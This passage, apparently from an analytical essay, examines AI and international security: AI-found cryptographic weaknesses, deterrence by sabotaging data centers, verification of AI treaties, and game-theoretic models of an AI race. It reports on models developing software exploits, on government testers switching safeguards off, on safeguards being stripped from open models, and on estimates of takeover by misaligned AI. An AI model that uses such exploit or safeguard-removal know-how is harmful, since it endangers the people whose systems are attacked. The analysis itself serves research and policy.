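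A better defense already exists. The American standards agency NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers. These use different mathematics and don't have the same weaknesses, so the attacker's advantage lasts until a system's owner switches to them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now but now aim for the first half of 2027. Less well-equipped organizations will probably take longer. If the weaknesses affect the encryption of messages, switching also won't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

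Until a state replaces its codes, extra spending on the old system adds little safety, because one mathematical discovery works against everyone who relies on the same method. After the switch, an attacker needs another discovery. Replacing codes is more purely defensive than most measures in AI competition. It keeps others out without giving the state a new way into their systems, so it need not alarm anyone.

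The first to discover such a weakness gains an advantage over everyone else, but would lose it by using it openly, because the victims would quickly switch to other encryption. It is better to read a rival's messages in secret. Governments can keep a mathematical secret for a long time. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and International Security* that the British signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of secure communication on the internet, years before it appeared in the open literature. They also warn that compromised communications can lead to forged messages and misperception, and so to escalation. In a crisis, a government that suspects its rival of reading or forging its orders may be less confident that it can safely wait.

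Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States also do this research, and that one of them could have made the same discovery and kept it secret. The two companies therefore favor looking for such weaknesses and replacing the codes quickly, rather than slowing the research.

### Pathogens

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats biological weapons as another area where AI could make attacks easier. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. According to the report, it is hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials and doing the laboratory work, would still stop novices.

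Defending against a biological attack seems to cost more than carrying one out, because a small group needs only one success while a government has to protect its whole population. The government may also need months to make and distribute a vaccine against an unfamiliar disease. AI could shorten that delay, since much of the knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen more dangerous also helps others detect and treat it. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and regular testing of wastewater work against many diseases, so a government can buy them before it knows which one it will face.

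Between two states, the attacker's advantage is smaller than these costs suggest. A contagious disease can spread back to the attacker's own people. It doesn't occupy territory, and it leaves the victim's nuclear weapons intact. The larger worry is groups that have no country to protect and so are hard to deter. Pruet and colleagues' list of open technical questions includes how much AI will reduce the resources these groups need. Rival governments share an interest in keeping such weapons from these groups, so they have a reason to cooperate here even if they compete everywhere else.

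### Could a lead in AI disarm a nuclear power?

If AI helped only hackers and terrorists, a state could fall behind and still be safe behind its nuclear weapons. People who expect AI to bring a decisive advantage deny this. Their argument needs five premises:

1. One state gains a large lead in AI.
2. The lead lets it develop military technology much faster than its rival.
3. The new technology can destroy the rival's nuclear weapons, cut the rival's leaders off from them, or shoot down whatever they launch.
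4. The leading state can put the technology into service before the rival notices and adapts.
5. Its leaders trust the technology enough to stake their own cities on it.

If all five are true, the leading state could disarm its rival, or make it obey by threatening to disarm it. The conclusion is less likely than any single premise. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 3 percent.

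A lead in AI could be broad. Pruet and colleagues, in a paper for OpenAI, observe that models have tended to improve in mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so whoever reaches one important threshold first may reach many first. But they add that many groups are not far behind the leaders.

Pruet and colleagues use missile submarines to illustrate faster military science. Suppose that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, submarine detection would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that boat's service. In Jervis's terms, an enemy could now find submarines that used to stay hidden. This is a thought experiment, but scientists are using AI to pick out the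 faint magnetic traces of a hull and to look for better superconductors, which would make detectors more sensitive. Pruet and colleagues know of no confirmed breakthrough in superconductors.

Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, have examined the three ways of removing a rival's deterrent. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, they said that a state that could do this might be "unrivalled in its capabilities to threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries." But they doubt that AI will give any state this power.

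The attacker's main difficulty is that it has to succeed almost completely. Suppose the rival has ten submarines at sea, and the leading state has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, it has only a 60 percent chance of sinking all ten, and a single survivor could destroy many cities. Likewise, a missile defense system that stops each incoming warhead 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of stopping all of a hundred. The chances might not be independent, since a method that exposes one submarine could expose every submarine of the same type. That would make both complete success and complete failure more likely, and the leading state could not rehearse the attack to find out which to expect.

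The rival can also respond by using decoys, making its submarines quieter, moving its land-based missiles around, and keeping its launch systems off any network that a model like Astra could enter. Laying sensors across an ocean is hard to hide and takes years, even for a state whose scientists work ten times as fast.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead could nevertheless end mutual deterrence. Military planners have long considered a surprise attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, and a successful one could start and end a war between great powers within hours. A lead of a few months would not remove the physical obstacles, but a lead worth several decades of research might overcome them, especially if the rival's countermeasures had to wait for a new class of submarine. No state has ever had such a lead over another nuclear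 power, so there is little historical evidence to go on. James Fearon's doubt that AGI could free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation seems justified for the near future, but less so after that.

Deterrence can become more dangerous even if no state can disarm another. A government that merely fears for its submarines may keep its missiles ready to launch at the first warning, or allow local commanders to fire them if they lose contact with the capital. These measures protect the deterrent but leave less time to discover that an alarm is false.

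### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat to attack a rival's AI program can keep the peace, because no state will bid for dominance through AI when it knows its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

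The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference that spoils a model's training. It could then move to cyberattacks on a data center's power supply or cooling and, in the extreme case, to physical attacks. To keep a dispute from getting out of control, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centers away from cities.

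Whether a state that is behind would carry out the threat depends on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the state that is behind loses by attacking and can live with the result of waiting. If a small lead suddenly brings a decisive advantage, attacking may do it less harm than waiting. Roughly, sabotage is worthwhile if

chance that the rival's project would succeed × chance that sabotage would stop it × loss if the project succeeds

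is greater than the cost of the rival's retaliation. Suppose the project has a 50 percent chance of success, sabotage has a 60 percent chance of stopping it, and retaliation would cost 30. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the loss would be above 100. When the project is nearly finished and its chance of success has risen to 90 percent, a loss of 56 is enough. The temptation to attack therefore grows as the project advances, whereas a nuclear deterrent can stay in place for decades without any such deadline. Rivals also have to notice how far the project has come, which may not be easy.

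Under nuclear deterrence, each side only has to avoid attacking. Deterrence by sabotage requires governments to agree on, or at least guess correctly, what counts as a bid for dominance, because the same data center can serve medical research and military planning. Sabotage may also only delay the victim, which can rebuild its computers and may have copies of its models elsewhere. This weakens the threat, although a delay of several months could be valuable to a state that is close behind.

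Data centers are easy targets, as missiles were in the 1950s, but unlike those missiles, they are not a country's main means of striking back. If China destroyed an American data center, the United States could still strike Chinese ones with missiles, agents or hackers. It could even still use AI to hack, since a run against Zero Energy cost $168 and so needs very little of a country's computing power. Neither side can protect its own data centers by striking first, and the risk of losing them gives each side a reason for restraint, much as the risk to cities does under nuclear deterrence.

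Advanced AI projects are imperfect hostages. A state that is far behind has fewer of them to lose than the state it threatens, so the fear of retaliation in kind restrains it less. Sabotage also benefits the attacker directly by slowing its rival down. Destroying a city brings a nuclear power no comparable benefit, which is one reason nuclear threats can go without being carried out.

If states came to rely on AI in large data centers to direct their weapons and stop incoming attacks, the data centers would become much more like vulnerable missiles. A state could then disarm a rival by destroying its data centers, so each side would have reason to strike before it lost its own.

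Burying data centers deep underground would have opposite effects in the two situations. While data centers are hostages, a government that buries its own escapes the threat that is supposed to restrain it, just as missile defenses around cities would have let a Cold War superpower escape retaliation. Once data centers hold forces that a state needs for its defense, burying them removes the reward for striking first, as protecting the superpowers' missiles did.

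## Can offensive and defensive AI programs be told apart?

To judge whether a buried data center is a threat, a rival needs to know what its computers are for. With AI programs, this is hard to learn for two reasons. The owner may not allow a tour of the site (poor observability), and even a full tour would not show whether the program is offensive or defensive if the work inside serves attack and defense equally well (poor distinguishability).

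### One skill for repair and attack

Anthropic's work with Mythos Preview, the model it gave to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, shows how hard it is to separate offensive from defensive purposes. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and asking the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. If it found a flaw, it wrote a report with a working demonstration of the attack and the steps to reproduce it. The same report can help a maintainer fix the program or an attacker break into it.

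About a thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. They turned up several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching. This is a company's account of its own training, but Moonshot, a Chinese competitor, reports much the same about its models.

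For a short time, a model did have the defensive skill without much of the offensive one. In March 2026 the same team wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them." Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 built a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. An observer in March could fairly have called Anthropic's model a defensive tool, and its successor became an offensive one without anyone having to decide that it should. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name this new ability in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* as one of the main reasons for limiting the release. They were most concerned that the model could combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

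A list of software flaws, like the skill of finding them, can serve offense or defense. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, over 99 percent of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. The holder of such a list can report the flaws to the maintainers for repair or keep them for use in attacks, and the list looks the same in either case.

Jervis asked which country would want tanks if the other had none. That question isn't useful for a model like Mythos Preview. A country with no hostile neighbors would still want one, because its programmers make mistakes that criminals exploit. Owning such a model is therefore not evidence of aggressive intent.

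### Removing the dangerous half

Moonshot tried to create a difference between offensive and defensive AI that did not arise by itself. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company's open-weight model of that name got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Before publishing the model, the company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

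The company then measured the effect with its own test, based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and must make the program run code the attacker chooses. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent, and a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7 percent.

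The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, but it doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The higher failure rate matters to an attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw, but much less to one for whom any flaw will do. The small effect fits Anthropic's finding that most of the skill comes from general coding ability.

According to Maier, Moonshot said it did not want an open model to exceed what AI could already do in cyberattacks. It says that some closed models released at least three months before K3.1 Pro are still better at hacking. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review.

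Outsiders can check part of this, because anyone can download the model and test it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed AISI's hardest network. This confirms that the released model is capable at hacking. Outsiders can't confirm that the removal lowered its score by 9.5 points, because Moonshot has not released the unfiltered version for comparison.

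The unfiltered version, which Moonshot had to build to measure the difference, may matter more to a foreign government. A state that worries about what Chinese hackers could use learns little from the weaker copy Moonshot released to the public.

### Limiting access and adding safeguards

Anthropic left the skill in Mythos Preview and restricted who could use it. In April, only about 50 companies had access, according to The Decoder. Developers can also release a model to everyone with safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests or adding filters that block them.

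| Measure | What an outsider can check | How someone could undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing attack material from training | How well the released model hacks | Anyone can retrain an open model on such material; the developer can use an unfiltered version |
| Giving access only to defenders | Which partners the company names | The company can add users, a partner can misuse its access, or a thief can copy the model |
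| Safeguards on a public model | Whether the public version refuses | The developer can switch them off for chosen users; anyone can remove them from an open model |

When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks, TechInformed reports. The closed American models in the comparison ran with their safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. Switching safeguards off is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it also shows that safeguards constrain a company's customers and need not constrain the company or a government that works with it.

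Each of these measures can keep a hacking tool away from criminals for a while. But they don't show a rival state what a laboratory holds in reserve, so they do little to help that state tell an offensive national posture from a defensive one.

### Can safety research be separated from capability research?

Alex Ray's version of Jervis's table depends on a different distinction, between laboratories that favor safety and those that favor capabilities. Researchers disagree about whether safety work and capabilities work are separate.

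The best-known evidence that offensive and defensive AI programs cannot be told apart is the history of training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI systems do what people want. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method then became a foundation of commercial chatbots. Classifying the original research as purely defensive would therefore have missed its effect on the race.

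In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with a single measure of the models' general capability. Scores on many of the tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, rose with general capability. A laboratory could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

Other results in the same study support separation. A model's general capability barely predicted how well it resisted prompts designed to get around its safeguards, and more capable models tended to know more that could help someone build a weapon. Improving on these measures therefore takes work beyond making models more capable. Securing a laboratory's computers is another example, since it does not improve a model's capability. Moonshot's experience is also weak evidence for separation. K3.1 Pro remained competitive after the company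 cut some of its hacking skill, scoring 65.7 percent on a coding test by the company's own count, against 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

On this evidence, research results are easier to classify as offensive or defensive than the projects that produce them. An outsider can test how well a finished model resists misuse, but can't tell from an experiment's description whether it will end up helping offense or defense. A laboratory's published budget would therefore be weak evidence of its priorities, even if the figures were honest, because the laboratory decides which projects to list under safety.

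### What outsiders can see

The largest parts of an AI program are hard to hide. A data center takes up a lot of land, needs its own power supply and gives off heat. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a research group can make such an estimate from outside, a government with spy satellites and informants can presumably do better.

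Estimates of computing capacity based on a site's power supply have wide margins of error. If a site can draw 100 megawatts and each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site can run at most 50,000 chips. If an analyst can't tell whether these are new chips or older ones a third as fast, the estimate of total capacity varies by a factor of three. Sales records help, since only a few companies make advanced chips, but smuggling makes them less reliable.

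Computing capacity is also a poorer measure of an AI program's capability than tonnage was of a navy's, because better methods let a developer do more with the same chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 8,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years. Satellites cannot detect these improvements in method, which may consist of a few pages of mathematics.

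Kimi K3.1 Pro is a recent example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training a developer gives a model after the initial, most general stage. American and British testers measured K3's hacking skill in July, and according to NIST it scored 32 percent on an exploit development benchmark. By late October, the success rate on Moonshot's own test had risen from 33 to 81 percent. The extra training used a lot of computing power, but from outside it would have looked like any other work in a data center.

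Outsiders also can't see the purpose of a training run. A developer can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next, and the new model may be good at both medical research and breaking into networks. Outsiders usually hear about an unreleased model only when its developer chooses to talk about it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they announced the weaknesses in cryptography.

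### The problem of knowing when to sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for deterrence by sabotage requires states to notice a rival's bid for dominance in time to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that they often won't. The proposal relies mainly on watching chips, computing power and data centers, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

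The commentary adds three difficulties. Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. The work is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United States alone, and some have several sites. Finally, the spying a state needs to monitor a rival's program is the same spying it needs to steal from it, so the rival cannot tell whether the spying is reassuring or threatening.

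A watching state can therefore make two mistakes. If China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, the state may mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack. It may also miss a new design and do nothing. Suppose one in 20 large buildups is a bid for dominance, and intelligence analysts recognize 90 percent of those bids but wrongly raise the alarm over 10 percent of the other buildups. For every 1,000 buildups, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third of the alarms would be correct.

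In the earlier sabotage calculation, attacking a nearly finished project was worthwhile if the threatened loss was above 56, assuming the attacker knew the project was a bid for dominance. If there is only a one-in-three chance that it is, the loss has to be above about 170 to justify an attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated part of the objection. They want states to develop ways to tell destabilizing projects from data centers that only serve consumers. They think spying on AI projects is relatively easy, and they expect AI to help with verification once development needs fewer computers and becomes less centralized. AI Frontiers replies that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

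Katzke and Futerman, writing before the proposal appeared, give a different answer. They argue that a state could hardly keep a superintelligence project secret, because rivals could monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. Detection also doesn't have to be certain to deter, since a government may decide against such a project if there is a fair chance that a rival will find and wreck it.

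That is a good reply to the worry about missed bids, but not to the worry about false alarms. The DeepSeek surprise is also compatible with Katzke and Futerman's claim, because nobody was hiding the company's existence. Officials misjudged how far it had got with the computers it had. A state might likewise know all about a rival's largest project and still be wrong by a year about when it will succeed.

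### Proposals for verification

Rivals who want an agreement can let each other observe more than satellites detect. The main proposals for doing this differ in what they measure and how much they would expose.

| Method | What it measures | What else it could reveal | What is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and power records | Size and rough capacity of data centers | Little that rivals can't already see | Which chips are inside and what they do |
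| Checks on chip location | Roughly where a chip is | Where the armed forces keep their chips | Whether an owner could fake the signal |
| Security features built into chips | How much computing a chip does, and of what kind | Possibly anything the chip processes, if the feature has a back door | Whether it would survive tampering by a state |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Whether the work matches what the owner declared | Models and methods, unless the device protects them | Whether it works at the scale of a large data center |
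| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know about a project's purpose | Trade secrets and unrelated military work | Whether people in a repressive state would dare to speak |
| Outside tests of models | What a particular model can do | Weaknesses in the model | Whether the developer has handed over its best one |

Location checks are the simplest of the proposals that involve the chip itself. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country its chips were in. Knowing where chips are would help enforce export controls, but it wouldn't show what they are computing.

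Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees go much further. A secure processor next to each AI chip would monitor the data going in and out and enforce rules that both sides had agreed on, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The processor could in principle report only whether the owner was complying. Coe and Vaynman showed that this kind of monitoring would always make an agreement possible. A tamper-proof case would protect the processor, but the chip's owner might be a government with excellent engineers and years to try to break into it.

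In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend using several methods at once. They identify six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. If each layer had only a 40 percent chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others, the six together would have a 95 percent chance. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them.

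### Proving something without showing it

Anthropic has already used one technique that such a system would need. Carlini and colleagues could not describe unpatched flaws in public, so they published a hash of the relevant documents, a short code computed from the full text. Nobody can recover the documents from the code, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the documents when it published the hash.

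A laboratory could commit to a record of its training in the same way. It would publish hashes of many short segments as it went along, without revealing their contents. Inspectors would choose segments at random, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust, and check that the results match. If 1 percent of the segments are false, checking 300 of them will expose at least one false segment about 95 percent of the time. If only one segment in a thousand is false, the chance drops to 26 percent.

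A laboratory can use a hash to prove that it had a certain record, but not that it has no others. Anthropic's hashes, for example, don't show that the company has disclosed every flaw it knows of. Similarly, inspectors could have a perfect record of one data center's work and not know that a second data center exists. Methods that check how chips are used therefore depend on methods that count and locate them.

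Outside tests have a similar limit. AISI and its American counterpart can test any model they receive, and a developer gives away little by letting them, as long as it trusts them to keep the findings confidential. But the results apply only to that model, and a state might submit one model and withhold a better one.

### A broad treaty and a narrow one

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is severe for AI in general. Vaynman and Volpe compared technologies by how easily their military and civilian uses can be told apart and how widely armies and businesses use them. Katzke and Futerman apply both dimensions to AI. They find that its military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart and that both armies and businesses will use it widely. This puts AI in the same group as cyber weapons and drones, for which Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements.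 Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed.

Katzke and Futerman think a treaty against developing superintelligence has much better prospects. Such a project would need the very largest data centers, which rivals can already see, so monitoring them would reveal nothing new. No economy yet depends on superintelligence, and states could protect military secrets by keeping the largest training sites separate from the computers that run military AI. They also argue that verification could be far from perfect and still work, because each side needs only enough confidence in the other to cooperate, and the dangers of a race make restraint attractive.

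The claim that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary AI development is doubtful. Anthropic built Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, and its most dangerous skill was a by-product. If superintelligence arrives in the same way, its training run may look like a larger version of the one that produced last year's commercial model. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder, and DeepSeek released R1 a month after they published their paper.

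A treaty can avoid the question of purpose by limiting size. The Washington naval agreements of 1922 capped fleets without deciding whether a battleship was offensive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a similar cap on the computing power used in a training run, which inspectors would check by tracking chips and verifying how their owners use them. But better algorithms can make the same computing power eight times as effective in two years, and ships of a given tonnage did not improve that fast. The proposal would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. This prohibition would be much harder to verify than the cap, because inspectors would have to judge what researchers are working on and would again face the difficulty of classifying experiments.

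Faster AI research raises the detection rate that verification has to achieve. In the earlier example of a secret weapons program, doubling the yearly chance of success more than doubled the required detection rate. AI that speeds up AI research could similarly raise a hidden project's yearly chance of success, and with it the required detection rate.

### How much warning an outsider would get

In Jervis's account, an aggressor gives warning because it must first buy and deploy weapons that others can recognize. With AI, the warning outsiders get depends on what they are watching for.

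New data centers give rivals the longest notice, because construction is visible well before the computers start work. Rivals can tell that a country will soon be able to train larger models, but not what the models will be for. A program that advances through better methods may not need a new building at all.

Defenders get shorter but fairly dependable warning that an ability is about to become widely available. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November, fits this pattern because it performs about as well as Anthropic's model from June. A hospital or a small country can therefore look at what the best closed models do now and expect criminals to have something similar within about half a year.

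A government that fears the leading laboratories gets much less warning. In March 2026 Anthropic's researchers described their public model as better at repair than at attack. In April they announced a model that could build exploits for every major operating system and web browser. Anyone who relied on the first statement learned about a month later that it no longer held, and only because Anthropic decided to publish. A spy inside the company would have known sooner, but other outsiders would have had no warning if the laboratory had kept its results secret.

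A warning loses value quickly as it becomes less reliable. In the World 3 example, a state that nearly always spots its rival's offensive buildup in time can hold back with only about 25 percent confidence in the rival. If it spots only one buildup in ten in time, it needs about 93 percent confidence, almost as much as it would need with no warning.

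## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

A state that expects little warning of a rival's progress needs a lot of confidence in that rival before it can hold back. That confidence would lead it to stop if the race is a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would race even if it were sure its rival would stop. Writers on AI have defended both descriptions, and much of their disagreement is about how likely a powerful system is to cause a catastrophe that also harms its builder.

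### Fear of losing and hope of winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he predicts that countries that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." The argument is that the United States could not tolerate being dominated, so it has to develop superintelligence first.

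This gives a state a reason to race against a rival that is racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the state also wants to race against a rival that has stopped. Some advocates want to win as well as avoid losing. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". An adversary who reads that has reason to think the United States would keep building even if everyone else stopped.

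The formula for national security in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* produces a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ, the security a country loses for each unit of its rival's capability, is above 1. Suppose each country can either hold back or add 4 to its capability. Advancing is the dominant choice because it makes a country 4 better off whatever its rival does. If both advance, each gains 4 − 4ψ compared with both holding back, which is a loss when ψ is above 1. If ψ is below 1, both gain from the race and have no reason to negotiate an end to it. The formula cannot produce a stag hunt because it has no term for accidents.

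Catalini, Hui and Wu, who wrote that paper, describe a similar temptation for companies. Checking the work of AI systems takes scarce human time. A company that deploys systems it hasn't checked keeps the profit, while much of the risk falls on everyone else.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman reply that if the assumptions behind the argument for racing are true, a race is too dangerous to want. They call the situation a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

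Katzke and Futerman identify three dangers to a state trying to win the race. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. The state might lose control of a system that, by assumption, can defeat a superpower's armed forces. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain. They also argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that this is when loss of control is most likely. If they are right, anyone who assumes the prize is huge cannot also assume the risk is small.

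If each of the three dangers has a 4 percent chance of ruining the winner, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 12 percent. But the third danger may not deter the people who make the decision, since they might expect to hold the power themselves.

### Adding a shared catastrophe to the payoffs

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet the type of game depends on it. A simple model shows how. Two players each decide whether to build a superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If somebody builds a system and it works, the winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*. If it fails, both get *D*, the payoff for a catastrophe. Let *q* be the chance of failure. When both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. The payoffs are then:

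- building alone (DC): (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD*
- both building (DD): (1 − *q*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *qD*
- holding back while the other builds (CD): (1 − *q*)*L* + *qD*

Because winning is better than losing, a player who expects the other to build will build too. The game is a stag hunt if building alone is also worse than mutual restraint, so that (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* is below 0. Since *D* is negative, this means

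*q* > *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

If winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe −9, the boundary is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. The table uses these values and sets *L* at −1, except in the last row. The last column gives the confidence threshold from the earlier stag hunt formula.

| Chance of catastrophe | Only I build | Both build | Only the rival builds | Game | Confidence needed to hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
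| 5% | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 11% | −0.10 | −0.99 | −1.88 | Stag hunt | 90% |
| 20% | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 20%, with *L* = −5 | −1.00 | −3.40 | −5.80 | Stag hunt | 71% |

Just above the boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, both players want mutual restraint, but each must be almost certain that the other will show restraint too. Cooperation is possible in principle but unlikely between governments that distrust each other.

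The last row shows the effect of a greater fear of losing. *L* doesn't affect whether the game is a stag hunt, because a player that builds while the other holds back cannot lose the race. But when *L* falls from −1 to −5, the confidence each side needs that the other will hold back rises from 44 to 71 percent. The domination Aschenbrenner warns about therefore doesn't make the race a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes cooperation in a stag hunt harder to achieve.

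If losing does a player no harm (*L* = 0), both players prefer a race to mutual restraint when *q* is below about 5 percent. They are in a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is between about 5 percent and 10 percent.

Estimates of the risk fall on both sides of the boundary. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave 75 percent for a scenario with a rapid takeoff and almost no safety effort. These are answers to different questions, so they can't settle which game the players are in.

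The boundary also depends on how bad a catastrophe seems compared with the prize. It is 50 percent if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. An elderly leader who hopes AI will greatly extend human life may weigh the two outcomes differently from a voter with young children.

### When the players disagree about the risk

So far both players have agreed on *q*. Suppose instead that A puts it at 5 percent and B at 20 percent. A will build even if certain that B won't, because A values building alone at 0.50. B expects this and builds too, because building is worth −1.80 to B and holding back −2.60. One optimist is enough to start the race, like a committed defector in Baliga and Sjöström's model. A treaty could still stop it, since A prefers mutual restraint to a race in which both build, but the treaty would need enforcement.

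Confidence in one's own methods can have the same effect. If each side believes that its own system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20 percent chance, both will build even if the other holds back. An outsider who averaged the two figures would get 12.5 percent and wrongly conclude that the two sides were in a stag hunt.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". The premium is the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the perceived difference in safety, here 9 × 0.15, or 1.35. The people who worry most about catastrophe may therefore hurry the most, if they trust their own laboratory more than the others.

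Tan sees this reasoning at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says it does not describe Anthropic's "Race to the Top", which he says means showing that responsible practices are possible and getting competitors to copy them. But he also says that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that follows the strategy therefore has some reason to stay ahead, even if it doesn't want to reach superintelligence first.

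### When the loser's system is dangerous too

If the loser also finishes its system, and that system can fail independently, a race creates two chances of catastrophe instead of one. With *q* at 20 percent and the original payoffs, racing is worth −3.24 to each player, worse than the −2.60 from letting the rival build alone. Holding back is then the dominant choice, so neither side needs to trust the other. It is dominant whenever *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent, so the game is a stag hunt only when *q* is between 10 and 11 percent.

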